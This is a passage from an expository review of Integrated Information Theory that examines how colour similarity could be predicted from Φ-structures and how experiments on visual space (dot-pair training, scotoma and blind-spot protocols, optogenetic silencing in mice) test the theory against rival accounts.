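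A distance matrix describes how brain states differ from one another, whereas a Φ-structure belongs to a single state. If a brain only ever responded to red, there would be no distances to measure, but IIT would still assign its state a Φ-structure.

The same activity can also come from different causes. Two circuits could each have two neurons that both fire for red and stay silent for blue. In one circuit the neurons excite each other, while in the other they are unconnected and the same input from the eye drives both. Recordings from the two circuits would be identical, so any distance matrix calculated from them would be too. But according to IIT, the unconnected neurons cannot by themselves form a single substrate, because neither affects the other. An experimenter could tell the circuits apart by switching one neuron off while the person looks at red and seeing whether the other fires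 less.

The clearest case is a neuron that stays silent for every stimulus. If researchers calculate distances by summing squared differences, the neuron adds nothing, so deleting it from the data leaves the matrix unchanged. (Deleting it would change distances based on correlation, but by the same amount whatever the neuron was connected to.) In IIT, a unit that is off still constrains what the system's earlier and later states could be. In the two-unit example, A was off but still had its own distinction. Destroying a silent neuron, or preventing it from firing, could therefore change the Φ-structure, and with it the experience, even though the recorded activity stayed the same. This would be very surprising under most theories of consciousness, and experimenters can test it by disabling neurons that are already silent.

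Hendren and colleagues compare information structures with the Perturbational Complexity Index, which they regard as a practical proxy for the amount of integrated information. Researchers obtain the index by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because the index involves intervening in the brain, which is closer to IIT's idea of causal power than passive recording is. Researchers have also checked the index on people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia. Nobody has made a similar check on information structures, since that would require a Φ-structure to compare them with.

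IIT's proponents use other stand-ins too. In *A survey of neurophysiological differentiation across mouse visual brain areas and timescales* (2023), Gandhi, Mayner and colleagues, including Tononi, measured how many distinct activity states groups of mouse neurons pass through in a given time. This count might indicate how rich an experience is, but not whether red looks more like orange than like blue. Other researchers have calculated integrated information from recordings, which requires further assumptions about how to infer causes from past activity. *Linking the Structure of Neuronal Mechanisms to the Structure of Qualia* proposes relating experience to structures derived from connectivity as well as activity. This is closer to what IIT requires, although a wiring diagram does not specify how each neuron responds to its inputs.

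Researchers could first use simulated networks small enough for a full calculation to check whether activity patterns can stand in for Φ-structures. They would present the same stimuli to many such networks, calculate the distances between activity patterns and between Φ-structures, and see how often the two sets of distances agree. They would need a rule for comparing Φ-structures, which is still missing, and agreement in networks of a few units might not carry over to the cortex. Consistent disagreement would still be useful because it would show which features of activity are misleading.

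Without such a check, results from recordings have little bearing on IIT. If activity in V4 failed to match people's colour judgments, the theory's defenders could reply that the Φ-structure might still match. A perfect match could support rival theories as well. For instance, *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology*, by Da Costa, Seth and colleagues, derives predictions about similarity judgments without using Φ, from the assumption that experience depends on the beliefs a brain encodes about the causes of its sensations.

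## Deriving predicted similarities from a Φ-structure

To test IIT itself, researchers have to work out from a Φ-structure which colours should look alike. This requires four things, none of which is complete.

| What a prediction requires | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| A substrate for colour | A conjecture about groups of colour-selective cells, without a detailed model of their connections |
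| A Φ-fold for each colour | A procedure that works on small model systems, which nobody has yet applied to colour |
| A distance between Φ-folds | A measure for the 2014 version of IIT, but no agreed one for the current version |
| A rule linking that distance to judged similarity | A general commitment that similar Φ-folds go with similar experiences |

### The functor proposal

According to IIT, an experience and a Φ-structure are identical. Instead of making that claim in a single step, Tsuchiya, Shigeru Taguchi and Hayato Saigo proposed in 2016 to approach the problem in stages, first describing experiences as one category and IIT's structures as another, and then finding out how alike the two categories are. They hoped to link the two with a functor, a map between categories that preserves structure.

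A functor maps each object in the first category to an object in the second, and each arrow to an arrow. It must also preserve how arrows combine. If the arrows from red to orange and from orange to yellow combine into an arrow from red to yellow, the corresponding arrows between Φ-folds must combine in the same way. According to Hendren and colleagues, the 2016 proposal was that experiments could show whether such a functor exists.

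However, the existence of a functor is too weak a test. A functor can send every colour to the same Φ-fold and every arrow to that Φ-fold's identity arrow, so a theory that gave red and blue the same Φ-fold would pass. A useful test must also require, for example, that colours which look different have different Φ-folds and that the distances between Φ-folds follow the judged dissimilarities.

Category theory does not supply those distances. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues explain that a category keeps only the relations between its objects and leaves out their internal details. This is convenient for describing redness, which nobody can break into parts, but IIT's claim is about the internal details. *Mathematics and the Brain*, which restates IIT in the language of categories, acknowledges that category theory is unlikely to improve IIT's detailed calculations and that these will need other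 mathematical tools.

### Cliques and kernels

Tononi and Boly propose minicolumns in the early visual cortex as the substrate. A minicolumn is a narrow column of neurons running through the depth of the cortex. The relevant ones are colour-opponent, meaning some colours excite them and others inhibit them. IIT attributes the experience of visual space to a grid of neurons, and Tononi and Boly place a small, densely connected group of these minicolumns at every point of the grid. They call each group a clique. Each clique specifies a Φ-fold, which they call a kernel.

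The same clique of neurons would support every hue at its location. Only its activity would change between red and orange, so a theorist would unfold it in two states and get two kernels. Tononi and Boly say the kernels should account for the similarities among hues, the relationship of hue to saturation and brightness, and the much larger difference between any hue and the timbre of a sound.

They also suggest why redness seems to have no parts. People can attend to one region of the visual field because the brain has connections that can boost activity in one patch of the grid. It may have no connections that can boost only some of the neurons in a clique, in which case nobody could attend to part of a kernel.

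Tononi and Boly chose early visual cortex, although Brouwer and Heeger found hues arranged in a loop in V4 but not in V1. No existing recording can confirm or exclude this choice, because Tononi and Boly expect the structure of kernels, rather than activity patterns, to match colour experience.

Tononi and Boly think that seeing a red patch involves the general concept "red" as well as a kernel. They attribute the concept to a different Φ-fold, specified by a hierarchy of neurons. People might therefore rate two reds as highly similar partly because both fall under the same concept. A prediction would have to state whether it concerns the kernels alone or also the concepts bound to them.

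Colour will probably be harder to calculate than space. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, point out that IIT's account of space uses a shortcut. In the simple networks it considers, a set of units contributes to the structure only if dividing the set in two always cuts a connection. In a row of five units, each connected to its neighbours, only the 15 unbroken stretches pass this test, out of 31 possible sets. In a clique, where all five units connect to one another, all 31 sets pass whether the person is seeing red or blue, so the wiring diagram alone would give every hue the same list of sets. Any difference between hues would have to come from the strengths of the connections and the current state of the units, so the shortcut would not be enough.

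### From similarity judgments to a colour kernel

Hendren and colleagues describe how similarity data could help. They call the colour kernel a placeholder for now, because nobody knows its internal structure. Their proposal amounts to six steps:

1. Identify the cliques that support colour experience and build a model of them, simplified if necessary.
2. Unfold a kernel for each hue from the state of the clique when someone sees that hue.
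3. Collect similarity judgments for the same hues.
4. Align the kernels with one another. Two kernels might line up in several ways, for instance by brightness or saturation instead of hue.
5. Search the kernels for a causal motif, a characteristic pattern of distinctions and relations, whose alignment reproduces the judged similarities among hues. In IIT's account of space, for example, the motif is a distinction whose cause and effect involve the same units.
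6. Treat this motif as what makes something a colour kernel, and use it to infer the structure inside a colour experience.

The fifth step requires what mathematicians call a commutative diagram, one in which two routes from the same starting point always give the same result. The starting point here is a pair of colours. On one route, a person looks at them and judges how different they are. On the other, a researcher calculates the two kernels, measures the distance between them and converts it into a predicted judgment. One way to write the condition is

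J(a, b) = f(d(K(a), K(b)))

where J is the judged dissimilarity of colours a and b, K gives the kernel for a colour, d is the distance between two kernels, and f is the rule that turns this distance into a rating.

Suppose people rate red and orange 2 apart and red and blue 6 apart. If the kernels for red and orange are 0.4 apart and those for red and blue are 1.2 apart, multiplying each distance by five gives both ratings, and the diagram commutes. If the kernels for red and blue are instead only 0.3 apart, no rule that assigns larger ratings to larger distances can make the diagram commute.

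The choice of f affects how demanding the test is. If f can only multiply distances by a constant, the kernels must predict the ratios between ratings. If f can be any rule under which ratings rise with distance, the kernels only have to predict the order of the ratings. The weaker test is easier to justify, since nobody knows how people convert an experienced difference into a number.

Hendren and colleagues write that if IIT is correct, fully unfolded kernels should contain a circular dimension for hue and explain why red is closer to orange than to blue. They describe saturation and brightness as circular too, which is puzzling because on the usual account saturation runs from grey to vivid and brightness from dark to light, without returning to where they began. If IIT really predicts circular brightness, ordinary similarity judgments already count against that prediction.

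### The missing distance

IIT's proponents have long thought of the quality of an experience as a shape. In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) placed this shape in a space with one axis for each possible state of the system, so a system of four on-off units would need 16 axes. Later versions of IIT replaced the shape with other structures, so a measure of the distance between two experiences would have to compare something different in each version.

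In the 2014 version, IIT 3.0, the basic element of a structure was a "concept". *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* describes a concept as two probability distributions, one for past states and one for future states, together with a number, φ, that measures how irreducible the concept is. IIT 3.0 compared these structures using the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one structure into the other if each were a pile of earth.

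Suppose a concept gives unit B a 90% chance of being on at the next step in one structure, and the matching concept gives it a 60% chance in another. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.3 of the probability from "on" to "off". If the concepts are otherwise alike, they are 0.3 apart. To compare whole structures, the calculation moves φ between concepts instead of probability between states, so moving a φ of 0.5 over this distance adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the total. The distance between the structures is the smallest possible total over all their concepts.

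This would work for red and orange in one person's clique, because both kernels involve the same units. It would not work directly between two people whose cliques have different numbers of units, because their probability distributions would cover different sets of states.

The current version, IIT 4.0, uses a new measure that Albantakis and colleagues consider the only one consistent with the theory's postulates. A distinction now specifies one cause state and one effect state, and relations are an explicit part of the structure. The old distance compared whole distributions and did not have to account for relations, so it no longer fits these structures.

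A theorist could choose a new distance, but the choice might determine the result. Consider a clique of two units, A and B, with one distinction for A, one for B and one for the pair. Suppose their φ values, in that order, are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for red; 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for orange; and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 for blue. One distance adds up the differences between matching values. Another does the same but swaps A and B if that makes the total smaller.

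| Pair | Distance with A and B fixed | Distance if A and B can trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Orange and blue | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red and blue | 0.8 | 0 |

The first distance puts red nearest to orange, as people do, while the second makes red and blue identical. Yet the second seems closer to the spirit of IIT, which identifies the quality of an experience with the form of a structure and not with the particular neurons involved. A defender of IIT could answer that a real clique cannot be so symmetrical, and Tononi and Boly do require each hue to have a kernel of unique composition. This gives IIT a modest prediction that doesn't depend on any distance. Two distinguishable hues should not have kernels of the same form, unless the kernels differ in how they are bound to the rest of the Φ-structure. It would count against the conjecture if the wiring of the cliques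 turned out to be symmetrical enough to violate this.

Hendren and colleagues suggest GWOT as a candidate for the missing distance. It uses only the distances inside each structure, so it could compare kernels from different people and possibly align a kernel structure directly with a qualia structure. But standard GWOT works on pairs of items, and a relation in IIT can bind three or more distinctions.

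For example, three distinctions might involve units A and B, units B and C, and units A and C. Each pair of distinctions shares one unit, but no unit belongs to all three. Another three might involve A and B, A and C, and A and D. Each pair again shares one unit, but all three share A, and if they specify the same state for A, a relation binds all three. A table of pairwise overlaps would be the same in both cases, so a method that used only the table could not distinguish them. Hendren and colleagues report that Togashi and others are extending optimal transport to structures with such higher-order links, in work still in preparation.

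### What researchers have calculated from recordings

Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, came closest to the kind of prediction IIT needs. They reasoned that similar experiences should correspond to patterns of integrated information that are close together. They analysed recordings from six neurosurgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe.

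The main task showed a face to one eye and flashing colourful patterns to the other, so patients sometimes saw the face and sometimes missed it. In a second task, visual noise quickly replaced a briefly shown face. In a third, faces, houses, tools and patterns appeared in plain view. There were 22 conditions across patients, tasks and electrode positions.

The researchers took four recording channels at a time, which gave 11 subsets of at least two channels. For each subset, they estimated how much information its activity a few milliseconds earlier carried about its present activity, and how much of that information would be lost if the subset consisted of independent parts. They called this loss Φ*. The 11 values of Φ* formed a pattern, and the researchers measured the distance between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation.

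These patterns were better at grouping trials by what the patient saw than patterns built from entropy or mutual information, two simpler quantities. Entropy measures how varied the activity is, and mutual information measures how well past activity predicts present activity, without singling out the part that depends on integration. The advantage also held in three patients when the researchers compared only trials with physically identical displays, in which the patient sometimes saw the face and sometimes did not. In one patient with electrodes over the fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising faces, visible faces produced similar patterns in all three tasks.

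Most groups of electrodes classified the trials no better than chance, so the main analysis used the group in each condition where Φ* rose most after a stimulus. Haun and colleagues recognised that this could have favoured Φ*, and repeated the analysis with groups chosen by entropy or mutual information. Φ* still did best, though less well than before. They also noted that Φ* may have succeeded simply because each step in calculating it removes noise from the signal.

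The study had a version of everything in the table at the start of this section: four channels as the substrate, 11 numbers as the structure, a distance, and the rule that experiences of the same kind should be closer together. But the 11 numbers leave out the causes, effects and relations that make up a Φ-structure, and each electrode adds up the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. Nobody rated similarity; the study instead tested whether the patterns separated faces from other things, which is a much coarser task than predicting whether a face looks more like an upside-down face than like a house. Haun and colleagues say that their procedure is not a direct test of IIT.

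Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, used more of the theory's formalism. They recorded from 15 channels across the brain in each of 13 fruit flies, both awake and under isoflurane. They counted a channel as on when its voltage was above its median and off otherwise, then estimated how the state at one moment affected the state 4 milliseconds later. To keep the calculation manageable, they again worked with four channels at a time, which gave 1,365 sets per fly. They calculated a φ value for each of the 15 subsets of every four-channel set with the IIT 3.0 procedure, this time including single channels.

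Under anaesthesia, φ fell for subsets of every size, and Φ, the total for the whole set, fell in 12 of the 13 flies. A classifier trained on some stretches of a fly's recording and tested on others distinguished waking from anaesthesia about 9 percentage points more accurately with the 15 φ values than with Φ. When it was trained on some flies and tested on another, the 15 values had no clear advantage, so the extra detail may have been partly specific to each fly or to the placement of its electrodes.

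Leung and colleagues used the earth mover's distance inside the calculation, to measure how much a set of channels changes when a connection is cut. A colour test would need it to measure how far one experience is from another, which they did not do. Their study concerned how aroused the flies were, not what anything looked like to them.

Leung and colleagues also observed the flies' brains without intervening, so a shared input could look like a causal connection. They give the example of two flies that receive identical stimulation. A calculation based only on observation might treat the two flies as one system.

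Newer work covers more brains but is less directly about colour. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) applies a revised measure of integrated information to pairs of brain regions in functional MRI data from 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. The average fell under anaesthesia in every species, though not with one of the drug combinations used in mice. The revision matters because *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024) reports that the revised measure fell in parts of the brain when people lost consciousness, while an earlier measure of Φ did not fall consistently.

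Barrett and colleagues object to calling any such measure an approximation of Φ, because an approximation requires a definite quantity and some limit on the error. IIT's formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one, but under the usual ways of modelling a brain, its future also depends on earlier states. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the theory does not currently assign a brain a definite Φ, so they prefer the word "proxy". They also note that different proxies often move in opposite directions when the same simulated system changes.

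This seems right about the recordings, but it does not apply to a simulated clique of a few on-off units, whose structure is well defined and can be computed in full. Though such a clique would be a very crude model of the cortex, it could show whether densely connected units can produce a circle of distinct kernels, which nobody has demonstrated.

### Fitting and prediction

If a researcher overcame these difficulties, unfolded a set of colour kernels and found a feature that recovered the known similarities among hues, they would have fitted a model to data. To make a prediction, they would have to fix the feature first and then compare it with judgments they had not used to choose it.

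Three colours show how easily a search can succeed. Red, orange and blue have three distances between them, which can come in six different orders. A feature that has nothing to do with colour experience therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of putting them in the order that people do. If a researcher tries 20 such features, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

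1 − (5/6)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

or 97%. On average, more than three of the 20 would succeed.

A kernel would offer far more than 20 features, because a researcher could count its distinctions and relations, add up their φ values or compare how they overlap. Many of these features would be correlated, so they would not amount to thousands of independent attempts to find a match. But with 100 independent attempts, the chance of finding no match would be about 1 in 80 million, so the search could not count against IIT.

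Tononi and Boly describe a safer order, in which the researcher builds a detailed model of the substrate, unfolds it, and only then compares the result with experience. Grasso and colleagues likewise begin by unfolding the clique, but they describe unfolding as computationally prohibitive. A researcher who has a huge structure and doesn't know which part matters will also be tempted to look at the experience before choosing a part.

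### New colours, other observers and another sense

Researchers can look at some of the answers if they hold back the rest. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 20 irrelevant features orders several sets of three colours correctly, assuming that the sets share no colours and that success on one does not make success on another more likely.

| Sets of three colours | Chance that at least one of 20 features gets them all right |
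|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.5% |

Committing to a single feature after the first set is stricter. An irrelevant feature would then have a 17% chance of passing the second set, and a 3% chance of passing both the second and third.

The researchers would have to choose the held-out colours carefully. If they fit a feature to red and yellow and hold back orange, almost any feature that changes smoothly with hue will put orange between them. It would be harder to predict the purples from a feature fitted to greens and yellows, or to predict an irregularity such as the extra steps that people can distinguish between blue and red.

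Researchers could also test their choice of feature and distance on colour-blind observers. After making that choice using people with typical vision, they would model the cliques of someone with red-green colour blindness and calculate that person's similarities without further adjustment. The predicted similarities should place reddish and greenish colours close together. The researchers would need to decide beforehand whether colour blindness changes only the signals that reach the cliques or also how the cliques are wired, because choosing after seeing the person's judgments would make the result a fit rather than a prediction. A simple model of the cones also predicts that reds and greens will be close, so the useful evidence would come from finer details, such as differences between people with different types or severities of colour blindness.

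Studying a second sense would test other parts of the prediction. Hendren and colleagues suggest taste and smell, where people know much less in advance about which experiences are alike. This helps because a researcher who does not know the answer cannot adjust the theory to fit it. Hendren and colleagues ask, for example, whether most people would find a dry red wine more similar to a sweet red or to a dry white. Single tastes or odours would be a cleaner choice than wine, which mixes several qualities.

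IIT's proponents expect the cliques for each sense to have their own organisation, so a motif found in colour kernels might not appear in the kernels for taste. There is less reason for the distance measure between Φ-folds, or the rule that turns distance into a rating, to differ between senses. If researchers fixed both using colour and they also worked for taste, a lucky choice of distance measure would be an unlikely explanation. The claim that similar experiences have similar Φ-folds would have very little content if every sense needed its own distance measure.

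## Testing IIT's account of spatial experience by changing the brain

For colour, IIT's proponents still lack a model of the substrate, a Φ-fold for each hue and a way to measure the distance between Φ-folds. Their account of visual space is more developed. It identifies a type of cortical network and implies that changing its connections should change how far apart two points look. Researchers can test this without calculating any Φ-structures. They can change the connections, or find people whose connections have been changed by injury, and ask participants to judge distances.

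### Why space is the easier case

People can partly analyse spatial experience by introspection, which they can't do with redness. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), Ellia, Hendren and colleagues describe someone looking at the middle of a large dark screen on which dashed ovals appear. With two ovals, the person can see whether they overlap or whether one lies inside the other. With dozens, the person sees ovals everywhere but can't say where each one was. Ellia and colleagues, who include Tononi, argue that the experience contains far more structure than the person can report. A sceptic might answer that the person has only a general impression of many ovals. Even so, a theory can try to explain the relations the person sees between two ovals.

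Grasso and colleagues call the regions of visual space "spots". A spot contains smaller spots and lies within larger ones. Neighbouring spots overlap, and the overlap is a spot too. Without these overlaps, two locations would feel unrelated, with no definite distance between them. If IIT is right, the distinctions and relations in the Φ-structure must fit together in the same way.

Haun and Tononi (2019) argue in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* that grid-like networks specify structures of this kind, and suggest that such networks in the cortex are the substrate of spatial experience. In primary visual cortex (V1), where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring locations, nearby neurons are strongly connected, while those far apart may not be connected at all.

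In the earlier example of a row of five connected units, each of the 15 unbroken stretches can supply one spot. If the middle unit stops working, only six stretches are left, three on each side, and none spans the gap. If the units on either side of the gap are then connected, the four remaining units form a row with ten stretches, and its ends are closer together than before. The visual cortex is a sheet rather than a row, so routes around a hole would remain, but IIT's proponents expect a similar loss of space.

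### Flashing two dots together

If weaker connections go with greater distances, strengthening the connections between two groups of neurons should make the corresponding locations look closer together. Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tested this on 30 people. They used a training method that strengthens connections in the visual cortex of cats by making two groups of neurons fire at the same time.

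Participants looked at the centre of a screen while two dots flashed together off to the right, one above the other, 275 times in two minutes. The researchers put one dot in the upper half of the visual field and the other in the lower half because V1 is the only early visual area where the maps of the two halves adjoin. In seven separate runs, the dots were between 3.2 and 5.6 degrees apart. (A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.) Dots too close together would activate overlapping groups of neurons, while dots too far apart would activate groups with few connections between them. The effect should therefore be largest at an intermediate separation.

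Before and after training, participants saw a pair of dots on each side of the screen for a fifth of a second and judged which pair's dots were further apart. The researchers adjusted the pair on the untrained side until the two distances looked equal. This is a safer measure than a similarity rating because participants don't have to turn an experience into a number. Each person also serves as their own control, as in the comparison of central and peripheral colour.

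| Pair of locations tested | Contraction after training |
|---|---|
| Trained pair, 4.4 degrees apart for everyone | 3.5% |
| Trained pair, at each person's best separation | 7.2% |
| Trained pair, 0.4 degrees from the best separation | 2.6% |
| Trained pair, 0.8 degrees from the best separation | 0.8% |
| Untrained pair, 0.4 degrees wider than the best trained pair | 4.2% |
| Untrained pair, 0.8 degrees wider than the best trained pair | 3.6% |

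A contraction of 3.5% means a pair separated by 4.4 degrees looked as far apart as a pair separated by about 4.25 degrees on the other side. The effect was largest at 4.4 degrees, which corresponds to about 12 millimetres of V1, a distance its sideways connections can span.

The figure of 7.2% is probably too high. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's seven results and took the separation nearest its peak as that person's best, so a result that was high by chance could make its separation more likely to be chosen. Suppose training shrank distances by 2% at every separation, and random errors were typically 3 percentage points. The largest of seven results would then average about 6%. Fitting a curve reduces this problem but does not remove it.

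The untrained pairs also suggest that the trained pair contracted by less than 7.2%. If distances along a line add up, any wider pair that encloses the trained pair should shrink by the same number of degrees. A 7.2% contraction of the trained pair's 4.4 degrees is about 0.32 degrees, but the wider pairs shrank by only about 0.2 degrees each. A true contraction of 4% to 5% for the trained pair would fit these results better.

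Song and colleagues could not see what the training did to the brain, because the expected changes are too small for brain imaging. They acknowledge that training may have altered the signals arriving from the eye, the responsiveness of neurons at the trained locations, or attention. But they argue that such changes could not explain why the effect peaked at one separation, and that changes in incoming signals could not explain why untrained pairs contracted. The point about separation is a good argument against a change confined to the two trained locations, since the effect of such a change shouldn't depend on the gap between them.

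The result does less to separate IIT from theories that tie experience to activity. After training, a dot at one location may also excite the neurons for the other location, which would make the two patterns of activity more alike. A theory on which perceived distance depends on activity could then predict the same contraction. The result supports the idea that sideways connections help determine perceived distance, but someone could accept that idea and reject everything else in IIT.

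The main experiment used only synchronised flashes. A useful control would flash the same dots far enough out of step that the connections should not strengthen. If distances still shrank, that would count against the explanation in terms of connections. Researchers could also measure the distances among a dozen locations before and after training, which would give two full dissimilarity matrices and show whether the contraction spreads as expected in a grid.

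### The INTREPID collaboration

INTREPID is an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of rival theories design experiments together and commit to predictions in advance. It involves Tononi and two theorists who favour predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and that these predictions shape what we perceive. According to Karl Friston's theory, active inference, consciousness also requires sampling the world, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. In Cyriel Pennartz's theory, neurorepresentationalism, consciousness arises when the brain combines information from many sources into a rich model of the person's surroundings, whether or not the person acts. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares the three theories in detail.

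The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) describes a project, funded by the foundation, in which theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* names a second laboratory that will try to replicate each experiment. The three experiments relevant to space study mice with disabled neurons, the natural blind spot, and people with damage to the visual cortex. No results from these three appear to have been published yet. A further experiment, described in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, compares active with passive viewing and tests Friston's theory more than IIT.

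### Judging distance across a damaged region

Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person with a scotoma, a blind region in the visual field. If the visual cortex only supplies information to a model of space that other areas maintain, the person should lose what was visible in that region but not the space itself. According to IIT, that part of experienced space no longer exists, so two points on opposite sides of it should look too close together, with no blank patch between them.

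*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing test of this at two sites. The researchers hope to recruit 24 patients at each site, with a similar number of controls. They exclude people who are blind in a whole half of the visual field because nothing can then span the blind region. The most useful patients have working vision all around the blind region.

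The experimenters first map the scotoma with a small flickering checkerboard and choose three positions on either side of it where the patient can see clearly. On each trial, one pair of dots spans the scotoma and another appears in intact vision. The patient says which pair was further apart. Other versions use triangles of dots or, for patients whose scotoma is a complete hole, a closed outline around it. If a pair 10 degrees apart across the scotoma looks as far apart as a pair separated by 8 degrees in intact vision, the contraction is 20%.

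IIT predicts a contraction, active inference predicts none, and neurorepresentationalism allows for either none or a modest one. The "thin man" effect, in which things that span a scotoma look compressed, provides some precedent for IIT's prediction. But Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to assess the apparent width of the space itself, and it involved two patients and one kind of stimulus.

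The choice between the theories depends on how many patients show an effect. Contractions in most patients would favour IIT, contractions in few or none would favour active inference, and a mixture would favour neurorepresentationalism. This rule would work well if each patient's result were clear. Haun and colleagues simulated a patient who completed 300 trials and found that the estimates typically varied by about 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that the method would detect a shift of about 6% in 95% of cases.

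That seems too optimistic. If a patient had no distortion, their estimated contraction would exceed roughly 6% by chance 5% of the time. If their true contraction were 6%, the estimate would exceed that cut-off only about half the time, and the true contraction would have to be about 12.5% for the estimate to exceed it in 95% of cases. So if every patient had a true contraction of 6%, about half might show it, and under the rule the result would count in favour of neurorepresentationalism. The protocol has a category for patients with inconclusive data, which reduces the problem as long as nobody counts them as having no contraction.

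Besides changing the connections in a grid, damage removes activity, may reach neighbouring areas, and gives the patient months or years to develop new habits of looking. For patients who are blind in one quarter of the visual field, the pair across the scotoma must also cross the midline of vision, while the comparison pair stays on one side. Testing healthy controls can show how much that difference matters. The researchers were still collecting data when the journal published the protocol in November 2026.

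### The blind spot everyone has

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. The corresponding patch of V1 receives input only from the other eye. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, 't Hart and colleagues (2026) plan to test 32 healthy people in each of three tasks. Participants compare the distance between dots on either side of the blind spot with the distance between dots elsewhere, match the sizes of circles, and judge which way a moving dot's path curves. Coloured glasses let the experimenters show the stimuli to one eye at a time.

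IIT's proponents predict, with medium confidence, that we experience less space at the blind spot because less visual cortex represents it. The amount of cortex can't support this prediction on its own. Far more cortex serves the centre of gaze than an equal area at the edge of vision, yet a coin doesn't seem to shrink to a fraction of its size when we look away from it.

The other two theories predict the same effects on distance as they do for scotomas, but active inference also predicts that judgments across the blind spot should be less precise. Neurorepresentationalism is compatible with this, and IIT's proponents expect it too, though for reasons outside their theory. The experiment can therefore distinguish between the theories only by whether distances shrink.

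Earlier evidence makes a large effect unlikely. In the 1990s, Srimant Tripathy, a co-author of the new protocol, and his colleagues found little or no distortion across the blind spot. They might have missed a small distortion, but IIT's proponents have not said how small a distortion could be and still support the theory. Neurorepresentationalism allows for a modest contraction, so finding one would count against active inference without favouring IIT over neurorepresentationalism. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that the theories predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size.

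The protocol, published in January 2026, gave the end of 2025 as the expected date for results but reported none.

### Disabling neurons that are already silent

IIT's most surprising prediction concerns neurons that are not firing. Because silent neurons still contribute to the Φ-structure as long as they can fire, disabling them should change an experience, even though the activity in the brain stays the same. Leaving them silent but able to fire should not. (Grasso and colleagues print this prediction the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

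*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on mice designed to test this. A mouse sees two striped patches for a fifth of a second, one on each side. To get a drop of milk, it has to lick the right spout if the midpoint between the patches is right of centre and the left spout if it is left of centre, so it needs to take both positions into account.

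The researchers give neurons in the left half of V1, which handles the right side of the scene, a protein that stops them from firing when light hits it. On some trials, they shine light on all of this area except the part that responds to the right-hand patch and a margin of about a quarter of a millimetre around that part. This disables the surrounding neurons but leaves those that process the patch working. On other trials, the display is the same but the light stays off, so the surrounding neurons are just as inactive but can still fire.

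The most informative arrangement has the midpoint on the right. In Takahashi and colleagues' example, a mouse normally licks right on 70% of trials, licks left on 20% and does nothing on 10%. If the right side of its visual space collapsed, it would respond to the left-hand patch alone, and might lick left on 50% of trials and right on 35%.

The background on the screen changes how active the surrounding neurons are. In pilot recordings from two mice, a grey screen left them almost silent, a black one produced a little firing without a detectable effect on another brain area, and a static noise pattern produced enough firing to affect that area. The theories make these predictions about what happens when the light comes on:

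| Background | Surrounding neurons | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Almost silent | More left licks | No change | No change |
| Black | Weakly active | More left licks | No change | No change |
| Static noise | Active enough to affect other areas | More left licks | More left licks | A change in either direction |

The grey background is the best test, because both rivals predict no change and IIT's proponents are highly confident in their prediction of more left licks. That result would be hard for the rivals to explain. Their supporters could point out that "almost silent" means average firing was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the light might still suppress a few spikes that matter. The researchers plan to check this by recording from areas that receive signals from V1.

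If the light made no difference, IIT could still be correct, because the experiment disables only V1 and higher visual areas might support a coarser experience of space. The researchers try to limit this problem by using the smallest patches that mice can reliably see. They also say that a null result should not count for or against a theory without further evidence. That precaution is sensible with a difficult technique, but it means that the experiment as it stands can support IIT's prediction more easily than refute it.

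Mice also can't report how far apart two patches look. More left licks would suggest that the right-hand patch no longer guided the mouse's choice, but the patch might just have become harder to see. Disabling the surrounding neurons could make it harder to see if they normally help to excite the neurons that respond to the patch. Trials with only one patch can test for this, because mice should still detect the patch if it is as visible as before. Even if they do, a mouse could ignore the right-hand patch when comparing positions without experiencing less space. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't show whether some perception of that patch remains.

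A closer equivalent to the human experiments would be to train mice to choose the more widely spaced of two pairs of dots, then disable silent neurons that represent the space between the dots of one pair. IIT would predict that the mice treat that pair as closer together. Such a shift in a distance judgment would be more specific than a general failure to use one side of the scene.

In February 2025, Takahashi and colleagues described their data collection as being at an early stage.

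### Predictions about time

Grasso and colleagues also list predictions about time, from 2025 work by Comolatti and others. IIT attributes the feeling of time flowing to grids whose connections run in one direction, and its proponents think the auditory cortex may contain such grids. If a grid has more units, people should experience a longer span of time as the present. Activating one end or the other should affect whether a sound seems to be happening now or to have just passed. Changing the connections should make time seem to flow faster or slower even if activity stays the same.

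Judgments of duration and order could be used for time the way distance judgments are used for space. But testing the last prediction would require changing connections without changing activity, and training like that of Song and colleagues does not guarantee this.

### Images that look the same

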